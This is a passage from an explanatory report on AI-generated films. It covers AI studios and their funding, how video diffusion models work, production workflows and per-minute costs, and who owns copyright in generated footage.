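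Staircase Studios is more like Avary's company. Pouya Shahbazian, a producer of the *Divergent* films, launched it in March 2025 with a plan to make 30 low-budget films in about four years. Kenneth Lerer, a co-founder of the Huffington Post, joined as a partner, and the producer Lorenzo di Bonaventura became an adviser, according to TheWrap's *Staircase Studio, a New AI Production Company, Looks to Produce 30 Films*. Shahbazian thanked "our investors" but did not name the others or say how much they had invested.

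Shahbazian says he had sold 150 projects to Hollywood studios over 15 years, but he complained of inefficiency and of studios that were afraid to take risks. When he announced the company, it already had its own software, ForwardMotion, and had put the first five minutes of a film about the Dutch Resistance online, according to PetaPixel's *This Studio is Planning to Produce 30 AI-Generated Movies in Four Years*.

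The media executive Peter Chernin and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz have backed Promise, another AI studio, which is developing production software called MUSE. A partner at the firm said the investment showed confidence in how Promise combined technology with storytelling, according to World Screen's *Peter Chernin, Andreessen Horowitz Back Gen AI Studio*. The statement is weak evidence of the firm's motives, since investors rarely admit to following a fashion, but it is consistent with investing in a company because it has its own software.

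Businesses that sell AI video tools have raised much more than Avary would need for three cheap films. Besides Runway's $500 million, Higgsfield raised $80 million at a valuation of $1.3 billion, according to *Dream machine* (2026). An investor can compare such a business with other software companies, which is harder to do with a studio that hasn't released a film.

Staircase and Promise have also found backers for AI films. It is unclear whether the label persuaded those backers, because both studios also offered experienced people and their own software, and Staircase promised cheap films in large numbers. Avary's pitch probably had a similar mixture. The word "AI" may well have got him meetings that a script would not, but on this evidence it is unlikely to have raised the money alone.

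### AI washing

AI washing, which means overstating how much a product or company uses AI, usually to attract investors or customers, predates the current boom. In 2019 the investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European companies regarded as AI startups and found no evidence of AI in 40% of them, according to TechHQ's *AI will attract investors, but only substance pays* (2019). Some of these companies may never have claimed to use AI, since MMC's David Kelnar said other people assumed they were AI companies.

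In a more serious case, US prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the law on selling investments, charged the founder of the shopping app Nate in April 2025 with deceiving investors who had put in more than $40 million. He had told them that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the charges, the app automated almost none of the orders, and workers in the Philippines and elsewhere entered them by hand. In 2024, the SEC sued the founder of Joonko, a recruitment startup that raised at least $21 million, over false claims about its customers and its AI.

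Both companies were private, as Avary's is. *AI Washing* (2026), an overview by the law firm Debevoise, warns that a private company may face legal action if it materially overstates its AI to investors in a funding round. Nisli, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, says a founder's optimism becomes fraud when the AI claim is fabricated. Investors can easily miss the difference. According to a 2026 Fortune article, judging an AI system takes specialist knowledge, and buyers competing for deals may check less carefully than usual.

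Avary boasted that the word "AI" was enough to bring in money, and The A.V. Club reasonably asked how much AI the films would really use and whether he had simply recognised a useful marketing term. None of the coverage of his company, General Cinema Dynamics, accuses him of AI washing or of misleading anyone, and the company's partner plainly does use generative AI. A film could honestly carry the label whether a model generated every shot or only a few backgrounds, but investors could expect very different savings in the two cases.

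## How AI-driven films are made, and whether AI is only visual effects

Films labeled as AI fall into three kinds, depending on where their images come from. In a conventional film with AI-assisted effects, cameras and effects artists produce the images, and AI only helps people work on them. A hybrid film combines filmed actors with AI-generated settings, shots or effects. In a fully generated film, every image comes from a generative model. These definitions cover only the images, so a fully generated film can still have human voices.

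### Films of each kind

*Verdun*, a short film about a family in the First World War, is a conventional film with AI-assisted effects. According to ACM SIGGRAPH's *Verdun*, the film's makers, from the French effects school ArtFX, combined physical sets with digital effects and used AI for rotoscoping and making mock-ups. Rotoscoping means tracing an actor or object frame by frame so that an artist can put something behind it. Mock-ups are rough versions of shots that help a team plan.

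Adobe's *Sundance Dispatch* (2026) describes a drama by Taryn O'Neill, which Adobe commissioned, as a hybrid of live action and generative AI. Doug Liman's *Killing Satoshi* also looks like a hybrid, since it has a filmed cast and JoBlo reports that AI may "adjust" their performances.

Neill Blomkamp, the director of *District 9*, released *Nightborne* in July 2026. The 13-minute film was generated entirely with Seedance, the video model behind the viral clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt. Allard (2026) called it a disaster in *Le créateur de Gran Turismo et District 9 fait un film*. Another Seedance film, *Hell Grind*, was shown around the Cannes festival in May and billed as the first fully generated feature, according to Tubefilter's *At Cannes, ByteDance brings generative AI films into the market* (2026).

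Darren Aronofsky's *On This Day… 1776* is harder to classify. According to *Hollywood Gets AI-curious*, in the newsletter massiveflux, he made the whole series with AI, in partnership with Google DeepMind and with funding from the software company Salesforce. Its images are fully generated, but human actors supply the voices and set the pace and feeling of each line, so part of the performance is theirs, much as in an animated film.

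*The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth* is close to the border between a conventional film and a hybrid. David Fincher directed it for Netflix from a script by Quentin Tarantino, and Brad Pitt plays the stuntman Booth. After people at early screenings in November 2026 complained about AI imagery, Fincher's uses of AI became public over a series of interviews. Lopez (2026), in *David Fincher and the Cliff Booth AI Snafu*, reports that dialogue was disclosed first, then wigs and eye lines (the direction in which an actor looks), and finally the insertion of actors into scenes.

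An actor may look best in one take and say the line best in another. Directors used to have to choose one take or call the actor back to re-record the line. Fincher combined the picture from one take with the sound from another and used AI to change the actor's lips to match. The cast still spent four or five days re-recording lines, and about 5% of the film needed conventional dialogue replacement, according to a Russian summary of Variety's report, Фильм Про's *Финчер раскрыл, как именно использовал ИИ в своём новом фильме*.

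The lead actors were unavailable for a beach sequence, so Fincher's crew filmed the beach without them, scanned their bodies, recorded how they walked and added them later. Fincher described this process in a Telegraph interview quoted by Strange (2026) in *Did David Fincher’s AI Brad Pitt Just Hand Hollywood the Blueprint*. Effects artists made "digital doubles" in much the same way before generative AI existed. Strange calls the figures AI versions of the actors, but Fincher's description fits either a generative model or ordinary graphics software.

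Viewers thought they could see more AI in *Cliff Booth*. According to *David Fincher's New Movie Is Apparently Stuffed With AI* (Landymore, 2026), the filmmaker Patrick Tomasso listed generated signs, fire and traffic, as well as faces that changed mid-scene. These are guesses based on the finished film, and Strange points out that people often blame AI for flaws that every film has. Still, Fincher himself has described altered mouths and wigs that move like real hair. The film is probably best classed as a hybrid in which most of the images came from cameras.

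### How a video model turns noise into frames

Most current video generators are diffusion models. To train one, engineers take a very large number of video clips with written descriptions and compress each clip into a smaller set of numbers. They then add random noise, like the static on an untuned television, in amounts ranging from a little to so much that almost nothing of the clip remains. The model receives the noisy clip and its description and estimates which part is noise. Software compares the estimate with the noise they added and adjusts the model slightly to reduce the error. After many millions of corrections, the model is good at separating plausible video from noise.

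To generate a clip, the software gives the model pure noise and the user's description. The model estimates what a clip matching the description would look like, and the software removes a little of the noise and runs the model again on the result. Early passes settle the overall scene, such as where people stand and how the camera moves, and later passes fill in details such as skin, cloth and leaves. After the last pass, a decoder expands the resulting numbers into frames.

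The model works on all the frames of a clip together and compares each patch of the picture with patches elsewhere in the same frame and in other frames. This is why a coat usually keeps its colour as its wearer crosses a room. Clips are short partly because the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the clip's length, so a 15-second clip needs about nine times as many as a 5-second clip.

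Faces and rooms change from clip to clip because the model starts each clip from new noise and carries nothing over from the last one. "A tired man of fifty in a grey coat" describes thousands of possible faces, and the model may produce a different one each time. A conventional effects artist builds a room as a three-dimensional model and can put the camera anywhere in it. A video model has no such layout, so if the camera turns towards a wall that no earlier picture showed, it generates a plausible wall, and may generate a different one in the next clip.

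Filmmakers can use the last frame of one clip as the first frame of the next, which keeps the join smooth. But any small error in that frame carries into the new clip, and after several clips a character's face may have changed noticeably.

The models of 2026 reduce drift in two main ways. They accept reference pictures as well as words, which leaves far fewer possible faces. Seedance 2 and Kling 3 can also generate several connected shots in a single run of up to 15 seconds, so the model generates a character's face for all those shots together. Neither method eliminates drift. A ninety-minute film needs at least 360 runs of 15 seconds, and something can change at every join.

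### How a generated scene is made

The short film *Catacombs* shows what this work involves. Kévin Mendiboure, a French director who had made one feature, wrote the idea ten years ago but found no producer, because science-fiction horror was expensive and French producers preferred comedies and social dramas. In April 2026 he saw *Zephyr*, a series made with Seedance 2, and decided the same day to rewrite his idea as a short. He finished it within a month, working alone for 242 hours and generating 3,229 images and videos, he told Creative Bloq in *How a filmmaker turned a 10-year-old unmakeable movie idea into reality*.

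Mendiboure started with a script. He then made a character sheet for each person, a set of pictures showing the face and costume from the front, back and side and in close-up. He based one character's face on photographs of himself and another's on photographs of his partner. When the characters were injured and covered in alien slime, he had to update every sheet before continuing, or the injuries and slime would have disappeared in the next scene.

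Creating the locations took several days and hundreds of images. Mendiboure photographed real places in Paris and used AI to turn them into sets. He also made pictures of the props, including weapons and a helicopter. Then he wrote a shot list, which describes every shot in the film, as he would have for a camera crew.

Next, he made a start frame for each shot, which is a still image that the video model animates. Mendiboure considers start frames the most important factor for realism. People who look artificial in the still also look artificial in the clip.

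Next, he generated each shot in a cheap, low-resolution mode, changing the prompt until the action was right. Then he switched to high quality and generated several versions to choose from. The first attempt was never good enough. He sometimes spent ten hours on ten seconds of film, and a transition involving the helicopter took about that long.

A shot with a fault doesn't always have to be generated again. Some tools can replace just the faulty part of a picture, such as a deformed hand, and an editor can cut away before a fault appears.

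A filmmaker can record actors before or after making the pictures and have a model fit the mouths to the recording, or give a model such as Seedance 2 the lines and have it generate the speech and lip movements together. Recording actors gives the director more control over how a line sounds. Generating them together is quicker, but if the voice is wrong, the director may have to discard a good picture too.

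Mendiboure had to edit while he generated clips, whereas editing normally follows a shoot. He could see whether the light, costumes and positions matched only by placing each clip next to its neighbours. Some clips took between eight and eighteen minutes to render, and he edited while he waited. He produced 3,229 images and videos, an average of one every four and a half minutes, so many must have been stills or quick drafts, unless he generated several at once.

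A film meant for theatres also needs to be upscaled, because an ordinary high-definition frame has about 2.1 million pixels and a 4K cinema frame has about 8.8 million. Upscaling software, which Topaz Labs sells, generates plausible detail for the larger frame, where more than three-quarters of the pixels are new. A blurred face in the background may look passable on a phone, but it gives the software little to work from, and the result will be visible on a cinema screen.

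### What was still difficult in 2026

Mendiboure expected the fights to be the hardest part of *Catacombs*, but quiet conversations were much harder. The models often broke the 180-degree rule, particularly with three people in the scene. Under this rule, the director normally keeps the camera on one side of an imaginary line between two people who are talking, so that one always looks right, the other looks left, and they seem to face each other. If the camera crosses the line, both may appear to look the same way. Viewers may not notice if a wall changes during an explosion, but they are more likely to notice in a conversation, where they have little to look at except faces and the room.

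Filmmakers who spoke in September, five months after *Zephyr* had impressed Mendiboure, still described the work as slow. David Bianchi, an actor and director, told a conference that making AI cinema was "an egregious amount of work". He gave the example of a clip lasting three minutes and 38 seconds, which took a team of four more than 200 hours and 1,200 renders, according to Seitz (2026), in *AI Creators Want You to Know AI Filmmaking Is Still 'F--king Hard'*. That is more than five renders and about 55 minutes of work for each second on screen. In an interview the same month, *Making an 11-minute animated short using AI exposed serious creative limits* (Dean, 2026), Guillermo Miranda and Javier de la Chica, who had made an 11-minute *Don Quixote*, discussed what AI still could not do.

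At Bianchi's rate, a fully generated ninety-minute film would take about 5,000 hours and 30,000 renders. Four people working forty hours a week could do it in a little over seven months, so Avary's ten-month schedule for the Christmas film was not absurd. The estimate is probably low, though, because a feature has more scenes to keep consistent and usually a lot of dialogue.

These practitioners all have reason to stress their own labour, because critics accuse them of only pressing a button. But Mendiboure and Bianchi are also enthusiastic about the technology, and both gave specific numbers that are hard to reconcile with the idea that the work is easy.

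### The case for calling it visual effects

There is a good case for Avary's remark to Joe Rogan, "All it is, is visual effects". For decades, effects artists have added crowds, extended sets and put actors' faces on stunt performers. In *Beowulf* they replaced almost everything that a camera would normally record. If audiences accept this work as visual effects, a new tool for the same jobs does not obviously need another name.

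Fincher has made this argument with a better example. His crew used computer graphics to change Pitt's age in *The Curious Case of Benjamin Button* (2008), and he used AI to make actors younger for flashbacks in *Cliff Booth*. He told the Telegraph that the older process was much harder and "much more opaque", and that people who hate AI should have regarded that process as "a moral transgression". He seems to be right about shots like this, because with either method the crew films an actor's performance and the audience sees a younger face.

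### Performance, camera and set

The comparison to visual effects works less well when nobody filmed anything, because effects normally add to a performance or change how it looks and rarely supply the performance.

| Film | Performance | Camera | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beowulf* | Actors, through motion capture | Virtual, under the director's control | Computer graphics by artists |
| *Cliff Booth* | Filmed actors, with some altered lips and inserted figures | Mostly real | Mostly real |
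| *On This Day… 1776* | Human voices, generated faces and bodies | Generated | Generated |
| *Catacombs* | Generated faces and bodies | Generated, guided by a shot list | Generated, partly from photographs |

Even in *Beowulf*, the example Avary chose, actors supplied the characters' movements and voices. In *Catacombs*, Mendiboure lent a character his face but did not act the part. Mendiboure had planned a profile shot for the scene in which the character confesses his guilt about his brother, but the model generated an extreme close-up from above. He found it so much more moving that he kept it and rewrote his shot list. Effects software does not produce an unrequested shot with the acting already in it, though an effects supervisor may suggest a better angle.

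Generated films can fairly be defended as films, since directors have always chosen among things they did not make. Mendiboure himself compares such accidents to an actor improvising something better than the script. Animated films also have no camera or set in the ordinary sense, and nobody thinks less of them for it. But these comparisons don't support Avary's claim about visual effects, because neither an actor's improvisation nor an animator's drawing is a visual effect.

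Fincher treats performance as off limits. "There are no sliders that allow me to change performance," he said, calling an actor's behaviour "sacred". His own method makes that limit a little less clear, because joining a face from one take to a voice from another creates a moment that no actor performed. Editors have long done something similar when the speaker's mouth is out of sight, and AI lets them do it in close-up.

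Fincher would like to use AI for more of the camera work. On a podcast recorded before the complaints about *Cliff Booth*, he imagined building a real set, hiring the usual crew and filming the master, a take that covers a whole scene, 20 or 25 times. The A.V. Club's *David Fincher says AI is great for fixing all the imperfect humans* reports that AI would then correct the focus and move stray hair away from an actor's eyes. According to Фильм Про, it would also create close-ups from the footage. This hybrid film would have human performances and real sets, but many of its shots would not come directly from a camera. "Visual effects" would still reasonably describe most of the AI work.

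AI and computer graphics also produce different mistakes. Bad computer graphics tend to look weightless or too clean. In the *Cliff Booth* trailer, viewers noticed two people riding a wagon backwards, apparently holding the reins of horses behind them. An artist building that wagon by hand would have had to put the horses at the wrong end to make the same mistake. More careful checking would catch such errors, so this difference is not permanent. Strange watched the whole film and did not remember any moment when AI spoiled the illusion.

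### What the model learned from

Another objection is that a general video model must be trained on a vast amount of existing footage, much of it made by people who never agreed to its use. An effects artist who builds a dragon may have studied other people's dragons, but the artist's software did not need those pictures to work. Whether training on footage without its makers' consent is lawful is in dispute.

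Effects artists also use software that learns, so training alone does not distinguish AI generation from visual effects. The makers of *Verdun* used CopyCat for part of their rotoscoping. The tool learns a task from a few frames an artist has finished, then repeats it on the rest. The difference is that CopyCat can learn from the production's own frames, while Seedance comes already trained on other people's work.

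Avary's defenders have a better reply, and it is correct about the definition of visual effects: the origin of a tool does not change the job it does. A video model trained only on footage the company had paid for would generate the same kinds of shots, and the objection would disappear. But Avary was answering people who are hostile to AI, and calling the result only visual effects does not address the complaint many of them have, that companies train models on footage they haven't paid for.

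Avary's statement is accurate for a film like *Verdun* and mostly accurate for *Cliff Booth*. It is wrong for *Catacombs* and *Nightborne*, where the model generated the faces, the movement and the places. It fairly describes his own films only if actors perform in them.

### What Massive's statement leaves open

Massive Studios says Avary's films will blend traditional filmmaking and AI. That suggests hybrids, but it would also fit *Catacombs*. Mendiboure wrote a script, designed sets and planned every shot for that film, and he described his preparation as "exactly like a traditional film". A studio could call that a blend without hiring an actor. Because Massive is built around AI tools, it is more likely to mean it that way than an ordinary production company would be.

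The statement also uses one phrase to describe three quite different films. Mendiboure's experience suggests that AI generation would suit the war epic's battles better than its love scenes. A family Christmas film probably consists largely of people talking in the same few rooms, which was the hardest kind of material to generate with the models of 2026. It would be safer to film actors for those scenes and generate the snow, streets and crowds around them. A cast list would show whether Avary and Massive chose that method.

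## What a minute of AI-made film costs

Avary told Rogan that a minute of work that once cost a million dollars now costs $5,000 "to do it really, really well". At those prices, the cost of ninety minutes has fallen 200-fold, from $90 million to $450,000.

In the quotation Parkel printed, Avary gives the figures shortly after saying that AI is only visual effects, and Rude Vulture took both figures to be prices for sophisticated effects. That is the natural reading of the old price, since very few films cost a million dollars a minute from start to finish. The new price is harder to interpret, because it could cover all of a fully generated film but would cover only the generated parts of a hybrid.

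### The old price

*Beowulf*, Avary's own example of effects work, had a reported budget of about $150 million and runs for 115 minutes. That is $1.3 million a minute for the whole production, including the actors, so he may have been remembering that film. No Film School's *Doug Liman Just Shot a $70M AI Thriller in a Gray Box* associates budgets of $300 million with superhero blockbusters and *Avatar* sequels, which comes to $2 million a minute for a film of two and a half hours. A million dollars a minute is a fair estimate for filmmaking on this scale.

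Most directors who struggle to raise money are trying to make something much cheaper. A $5 million film that lasts ninety minutes costs about $56,000 a minute. The median European film of 2023, at €2.17 million, would cost about €24,000 a minute at that length. A horror film with a $1 million budget, more than *Obsession* cost, would come to about $11,000 a minute.

At $5,000 a minute, AI would cut the cost of that horror film by a little more than half, but only if generated images replaced everything the budget paid for, including the actors. If a $5 million drama spends a tenth of its budget on effects, free effects would save its producers $500,000.

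### *Hell Grind*

The best match for Avary's new price is *Hell Grind*, a 95-minute action fantasy made by Higgsfield. In a press release published by Woman.ph as *Trailer Launched For History-Making AI Feature Film, Hell Grind*, the company put the film's total cost at under $500,000, or at most about $5,260 a minute. Higgsfield's chief executive, Alex Mashrabov, estimated that a comparable conventional film would cost about $50 million, or $526,000 a minute, roughly 100 times as much.

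Computing cost $400,000, which left less than $100,000 for everything else. Fifteen directors, cinematographers and editors worked on the film, most of them in Almaty, Kazakhstan. If they received all of the remaining money, they earned at most about $6,700 each on average. That would be reasonable pay for the 14 days it took to generate the film. But Mashrabov told Screen Daily that the filmmakers had developed the idea and script over several years, and it would be low pay if it covered that work too.

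The team generated 16,181 clips to get the 253 shots in the first 25 minutes, an average of 64 attempts per shot. Finished shots averaged just under six seconds. Some shots took hundreds of attempts, particularly when several characters had to stand and move in the right places. Mashrabov compared the process to a slot machine.

All these figures come from Higgsfield, which sells AI video tools. According to Patton (2026), in *The Company Behind AI Film 'Hell Grind' Wants to Teach You*, the company does not claim to be a film studio. It has since published the prompts for *Hell Grind* to teach people to make films on its platform, and a low budget is good advertising for that platform. Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film* found Higgsfield's claims hard to trust because the company had made a side event in Cannes sound like part of the festival.

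The $400,000 may also be a list price that Higgsfield did not fully pay. No Film School's *Watch the Trailer for the AI Sci-Fi Heist Feature Film* suggested that the budget reflected what the clips cost, "or would cost", on the company's platform. If so, the figure is a better guide to what an outside filmmaker would pay than to what Higgsfield spent.

The $50 million comparison is weaker because without AI, the director, Aitore Zholdaskali, would probably have made a smaller film or none at all. Nobody offered him $50 million to make *Hell Grind*, and he had needed ten years to get his first conventional feature made.

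### *Killing Satoshi*

Doug Liman's *Killing Satoshi* cost $70 million, although its producers also promote it as an AI film. The thriller follows the search for the inventor of Bitcoin and stars Casey Affleck, Gal Gadot, Pete Davidson and Isla Fisher. The story takes place in about 200 locations, including Antarctica, Antigua and Las Vegas, and the crew filmed in none of them (Zemler, *Inside Doug Liman's $70 Million AI-Made Movie*, TheWrap, 2026).

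Oliver Scholl, the production designer, began work in October 2025. His team made drawings, renderings and three-dimensional models of the sets, then gave them to an AI program, which generated versions of the locations before filming started. The cinematographer, Henry Braham, used the program to plan the lighting of each scene.

The producers converted a former car showroom in West London into a studio they called the "gray box". They covered the room in gray because blue and green, the usual colours for replacing a background, had given worse results in tests. Large overhead lamps lit everything evenly so that AI could add each location's lighting later. Builders made plain stairs and platforms for the actors, and marked the walls with Xs where the generated scenery would go. The costumes, props and Affleck's prosthetic make-up were real. Affleck compared the work to acting in a play.

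The shoot lasted 20 days. Liman then began 30 weeks of post-production, with 55 AI artists to fill in the settings and light. The producers counted 107 cast members, 100 crew on the shoot and 54 other crew.

They promoted the film as the first "fully-generated" AI feature of studio quality, though it is a hybrid because the audience will see filmed actors. Ryan Kavanaugh, one of the producers, told TheWrap that "the performances are the performances", but No Film School reported that AI would adjust the actors' lips, faces and bodies to avoid reshoots.

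Kavanaugh said a conventional version would have cost more than $300 million. No Film School doubted that a thriller about a journalist could cost so much, and asked whether the film was really a demonstration to sell the services of Acme AI & FX, the company Kavanaugh and his partners had founded around the film. Kavanaugh called the $300 million version "obviously unproducible". A conventional producer would have cut most of the 200 locations, so the fair comparison is with that smaller film, which nobody has budgeted.

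Even if the saving is real, a two-hour film made for $70 million costs about $583,000 a minute, more than 100 times Avary's figure. The AI artists probably account for little of that. At an assumed $3,000 a week each, 55 people would cost about $5 million over 30 weeks. The producers did not say how they spent the rest, but they had to pay well-known actors, a well-known director and more than 250 other people.

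### Staircase Studios

Staircase Studios plans to make 30 films for no more than $500,000 each. A ninety-minute film at that limit would cost about $5,600 a minute, close to both *Hell Grind* and Avary's figure. But Staircase intends to hire actors and base the generated footage on their voices and expressions. Its first project, *The Woman With Red Hair*, has an existing script and at least four credited performers, according to TheWrap. If the company keeps to its budget, it will show that a film can include human performances at about Avary's price. The limit is a target from the company's launch, though, and does not show what any film has cost.

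| | Cost with AI | Per minute | Claimed conventional cost | Claimed saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avary's figures, for 90 minutes | $450,000 | $5,000 | $90 million | 200-fold |
| *Hell Grind*, 95 minutes | Under $500,000 | Under $5,260 | $50 million | 100-fold |
| Staircase's target, if 90 minutes | $500,000 or less | $5,600 or less | None given | None given |
| *Killing Satoshi*, if 120 minutes | $70 million | $583,000 | Over $300 million | About 4-fold |

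### An estimate from below

Another way to check Avary's figure is to add up the cost of generating each clip. A ninety-minute film lasts 5,400 seconds. If each shot lasts six seconds, about the average in *Hell Grind*, and the filmmakers generate six seconds at each attempt, they need 900 usable clips.

In November 2026 the Chinese company ByteDance, which makes the Seedance model used for *Hell Grind*, began selling developers access to a newer and cheaper version, Seedance 2.5 Flash. It costs about 15 cents a second at 720p, which is below full high definition, according to *字節跳動開放平價影片模型 API 生成成本大砍逾三成* (葉, 2026). A six-second attempt costs 90 cents. If every first attempt were good enough, the computing for the whole film would cost $810.

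First attempts are rarely usable. *Sora 2 Costs Ten Cents a Second* (2026) quotes the software company Activepieces, which described the real price as "the sticker price times your attempts". People also have to write the prompts, watch the results and edit the film. David Bianchi's team spent about 200 hours on 1,200 renders, or ten minutes on each. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, each attempt costs $8.33 in labour, about nine times the price of the computing.

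| Attempts per usable clip | Computing | Wages | Total | Per minute of film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $810 | $7,500 | $8,310 | $92 |
| 10 | $8,100 | $75,000 | $83,100 | $923 |
| 33 (Bianchi's rate) | $26,730 | $247,500 | $274,230 | $3,047 |
| 64 (*Hell Grind*'s rate) | $51,840 | $480,000 | $531,840 | $5,909 |
| 200 | $162,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,662,000 | $18,467 |

Avary's $5,000 a minute would pay for about 54 attempts per clip, which is between Bianchi's rate and *Hell Grind*'s. That price is therefore realistic for generated pictures, provided the material is no harder to generate than theirs.

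A few difficult shots can account for much of the cost. If 800 of the 900 clips take 30 attempts each and the other 100 take 300 each, those 100 clips use more than half of the computing and wages. So a script with many conversations among three or more people could cost more to generate than one full of explosions.

The price of the model matters much less than wages. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash costs 7 cents a second at 720p, according to TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026). At that price, the total for 64 attempts would fall by only 5%, and free computing would lower it by 10%. Halving the wage to $25 an hour would lower it by 45%, so the team's location can matter more than its choice of model.

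Filmmakers can save on computing by making drafts at low resolution, as Kévin Mendiboure did for *Catacombs*. Google charges 2.3 cents a second at 360p and 20.9 cents at 4K. For the whole film, making all 64 attempts at 4K would cost about $72,000, while making 60 drafts at 360p and then four attempts at 4K would cost about $12,000.

Prices can also rise. DoNews's *涨价与降价并存* (2026) reports that ByteDance raised prices several times on Jimeng, its consumer video service, when it ran short of computing power. One creator calculated that the price of a 15-second video had gone from 0.65 yuan (about 9 US cents) to as much as 5.03 yuan (about 70 cents), almost eight times the earlier price, including a charge for skipping the queue.

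Wages make up most of this estimate, whereas Higgsfield reported spending at least 80% of its budget on computing. One reason for the difference is that Higgsfield's team worked faster. If the rest of *Hell Grind* needed attempts at the same rate as the first 25 minutes, the team generated about 61,000 clips. Even if all 15 people worked twelve hours a day for 14 days, they averaged only two and a half minutes per clip. At that pace, wages in the 64-attempt row would fall from $480,000 to about $118,000.

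Higgsfield's computing was also more expensive. Its $400,000 comes to about $6.50 for each of those 61,000 clips, compared with 90 cents in the estimate. The team may have generated longer clips than it used or worked at a higher resolution, and the total may include still pictures. Higgsfield may also have applied its own retail prices. With $6.50 for computing and two and a half minutes of labour per attempt, the estimate comes to about $5,500 for a minute of film. Faster work can therefore offset more expensive computing and keep the cost close to what Avary said.

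### Costs outside the picture

The estimate covers only generating and editing the pictures. A producer also has to pay for a script, or persuade the writer to wait for payment. Avary can write his own, but he would normally expect a fee for it.

If the films have actors, paying them could easily cost more than generating the images. One star who charged $1 million would more than triple the budget of a $450,000 film. Even a fully generated film may need voice actors. It also needs a sound mix suitable for a theatre, and music, which means paying a composer or licensing recordings.

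Distributors usually require insurance against lawsuits over a film's contents, such as claims that it copies another work, and lenders may want a completion bond. General Cinema Dynamics also pays for software and offices, and a price per minute may not include a share of those costs.

The largest omission for a theatrical film is probably prints and advertising, the trade's term for the cost of supplying copies to theatres and promoting the film. Copies are now digital and fairly cheap, but advertising is not. If a distributor spent $2 million promoting the Christmas film, that would be more than four times the $450,000 Avary's figure implies for making it. Distributors normally recover this spending before they pay the producer, so the film could bring in $2 million after theatres take their share and still return nothing to Avary's investors.

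## Who owns a film made with generative AI

A film distributor buys rights, such as the right to show a film in Germany for ten years. The producer has to own those rights before selling them. Chain of title is the set of documents that proves this ownership, including the contract in which the writer hands over the script, the agreements with the director and actors, and the licences for any music. If someone's signature is missing, that person may be able to block the release or demand a share of the income.

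Distributors usually require errors and omissions insurance, which covers claims of defamation, invasion of privacy and copying. The insurer normally checks the chain of title first. If it finds a problem, it can charge more or refuse to cover that risk, and the distributor may then turn down the film.

These buyers have two new worries about generated pictures. The pictures may have no owner, in which case anybody can copy them, or they may contain something that belongs to somebody else, such as a Disney character.

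### What copyright covers

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (January 2025), copyright can protect AI output only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements". Expressive elements are the details of how a work looks, sounds or reads, not the idea behind it. A human can supply them by giving the model a drawing that remains visible in the result, or by arranging the output creatively.

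According to Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability*, an author does not lose any protection by using AI as an assisting tool. David Fincher's use of AI to alter lip movements in *Cliff Booth* should therefore not affect who owns the film.

The US Copyright Office concluded that a prompt does not give the user enough control to count as authorship, even if the user revises it many times. The Office had prompted a model for a picture of a cat in a robe and compared the result with the instructions. The model had determined the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, and had added a human hand that nobody requested, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*. By the Office's reasoning, the 64 attempts behind an average shot in *Hell Grind* do not by themselves make anyone the shot's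 author.

The unplanned close-up in *Catacombs* illustrates the Office's point. Kévin Mendiboure chose to keep it, but he did not determine the angle, the framing or the facial expression.

Mendiboure could object that photographers also pick one frame out of hundreds and own it. The usual answer is that a photographer decides where to stand and when to press the button. That answer is less convincing against a filmmaker who plans every shot and supplies a starting picture for each one. The Office's report also does not bind the courts.

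The leading court case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, does not settle the point either. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built an AI system called the Creativity Machine and tried to register a picture it had made, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. As Bomboy (2026) recounts in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, the Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the refusal in 2025. The court held that the author must be human. Thaler had named the machine as the author, and so gave up the argument a filmmaker would make, that he was the author himself.

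On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal. A refusal to hear a case is not a ruling on it, so Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* goes too far in describing the refusal as essentially applying the rule nationwide. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the Court could still take up human authorship in a later case. According to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026), both sides of the debate had asked the Court to clarify the position of works that are substantially AI-generated. The Court left that question open too.

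In 2023, the Copyright Office registered the text of Kris Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and the arrangement of its pictures, but not the individual pictures, which Kashtanova had generated with Midjourney. The office could treat a film similarly, though that is an inference from a decision about still pictures.

### An invented scene

Suppose a screenwriter writes a two-page scene for a Christmas film. A girl hides in a closed toy shop on Christmas Eve and tells a wooden reindeer that her father isn't coming home, and the reindeer answers. A small team types prompts and generates 400 clips. An editor chooses twelve, trims them and puts them in order.

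| Part of the scene | Who determined it | Does copyright cover it? | What a copier could take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and detailed events | The screenwriter | Yes | The bare idea of a child confiding in a toy |
| A silent shot of the shop | Mostly the model | Probably not | The whole shot, for another film or an advertisement |
| The reindeer's face and colouring | Mostly the model | Probably not | The look, perhaps for a toy |
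| The choice, order and trimming of the shots | The editor | Yes, as an arrangement | Single shots, or the same shots in a very different order |

Anyone who uploads the whole film copies its script and editing, so the producer can still act against ordinary piracy. A toy maker is harder to stop. The producer may have no claim if the toy copies only the reindeer's face, but has a stronger claim if it also uses the reindeer's name and personality, which came from the script.

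Anyone who copies such a film takes a risk, though, because nobody can tell from the finished film exactly what a human drew or filmed. The producer's copyright application may help, because the Copyright Office expects applicants to identify any substantial AI-generated material and exclude it from their claim, and American owners generally have to register a work before they can sue over it.

The producer could fix much of this at little cost by starting with human-made material. If an artist draws the reindeer first and the team gives the drawing to the model, copyright covers the parts of the drawing that remain visible in the film. If a camera crew films a real girl and the model adds only the shop and the snow, copyright covers the footage of her. The owner of a hybrid film therefore has more rights to sell than the owner of a fully generated one.

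Weak ownership of the images could matter more to a shareholder in General Cinema Dynamics than to an investor in one film. A single film earns most of its income from people who pay to see it, but a company's sale price may also depend on characters it can reuse in sequels and merchandise.

### The Seedance dispute

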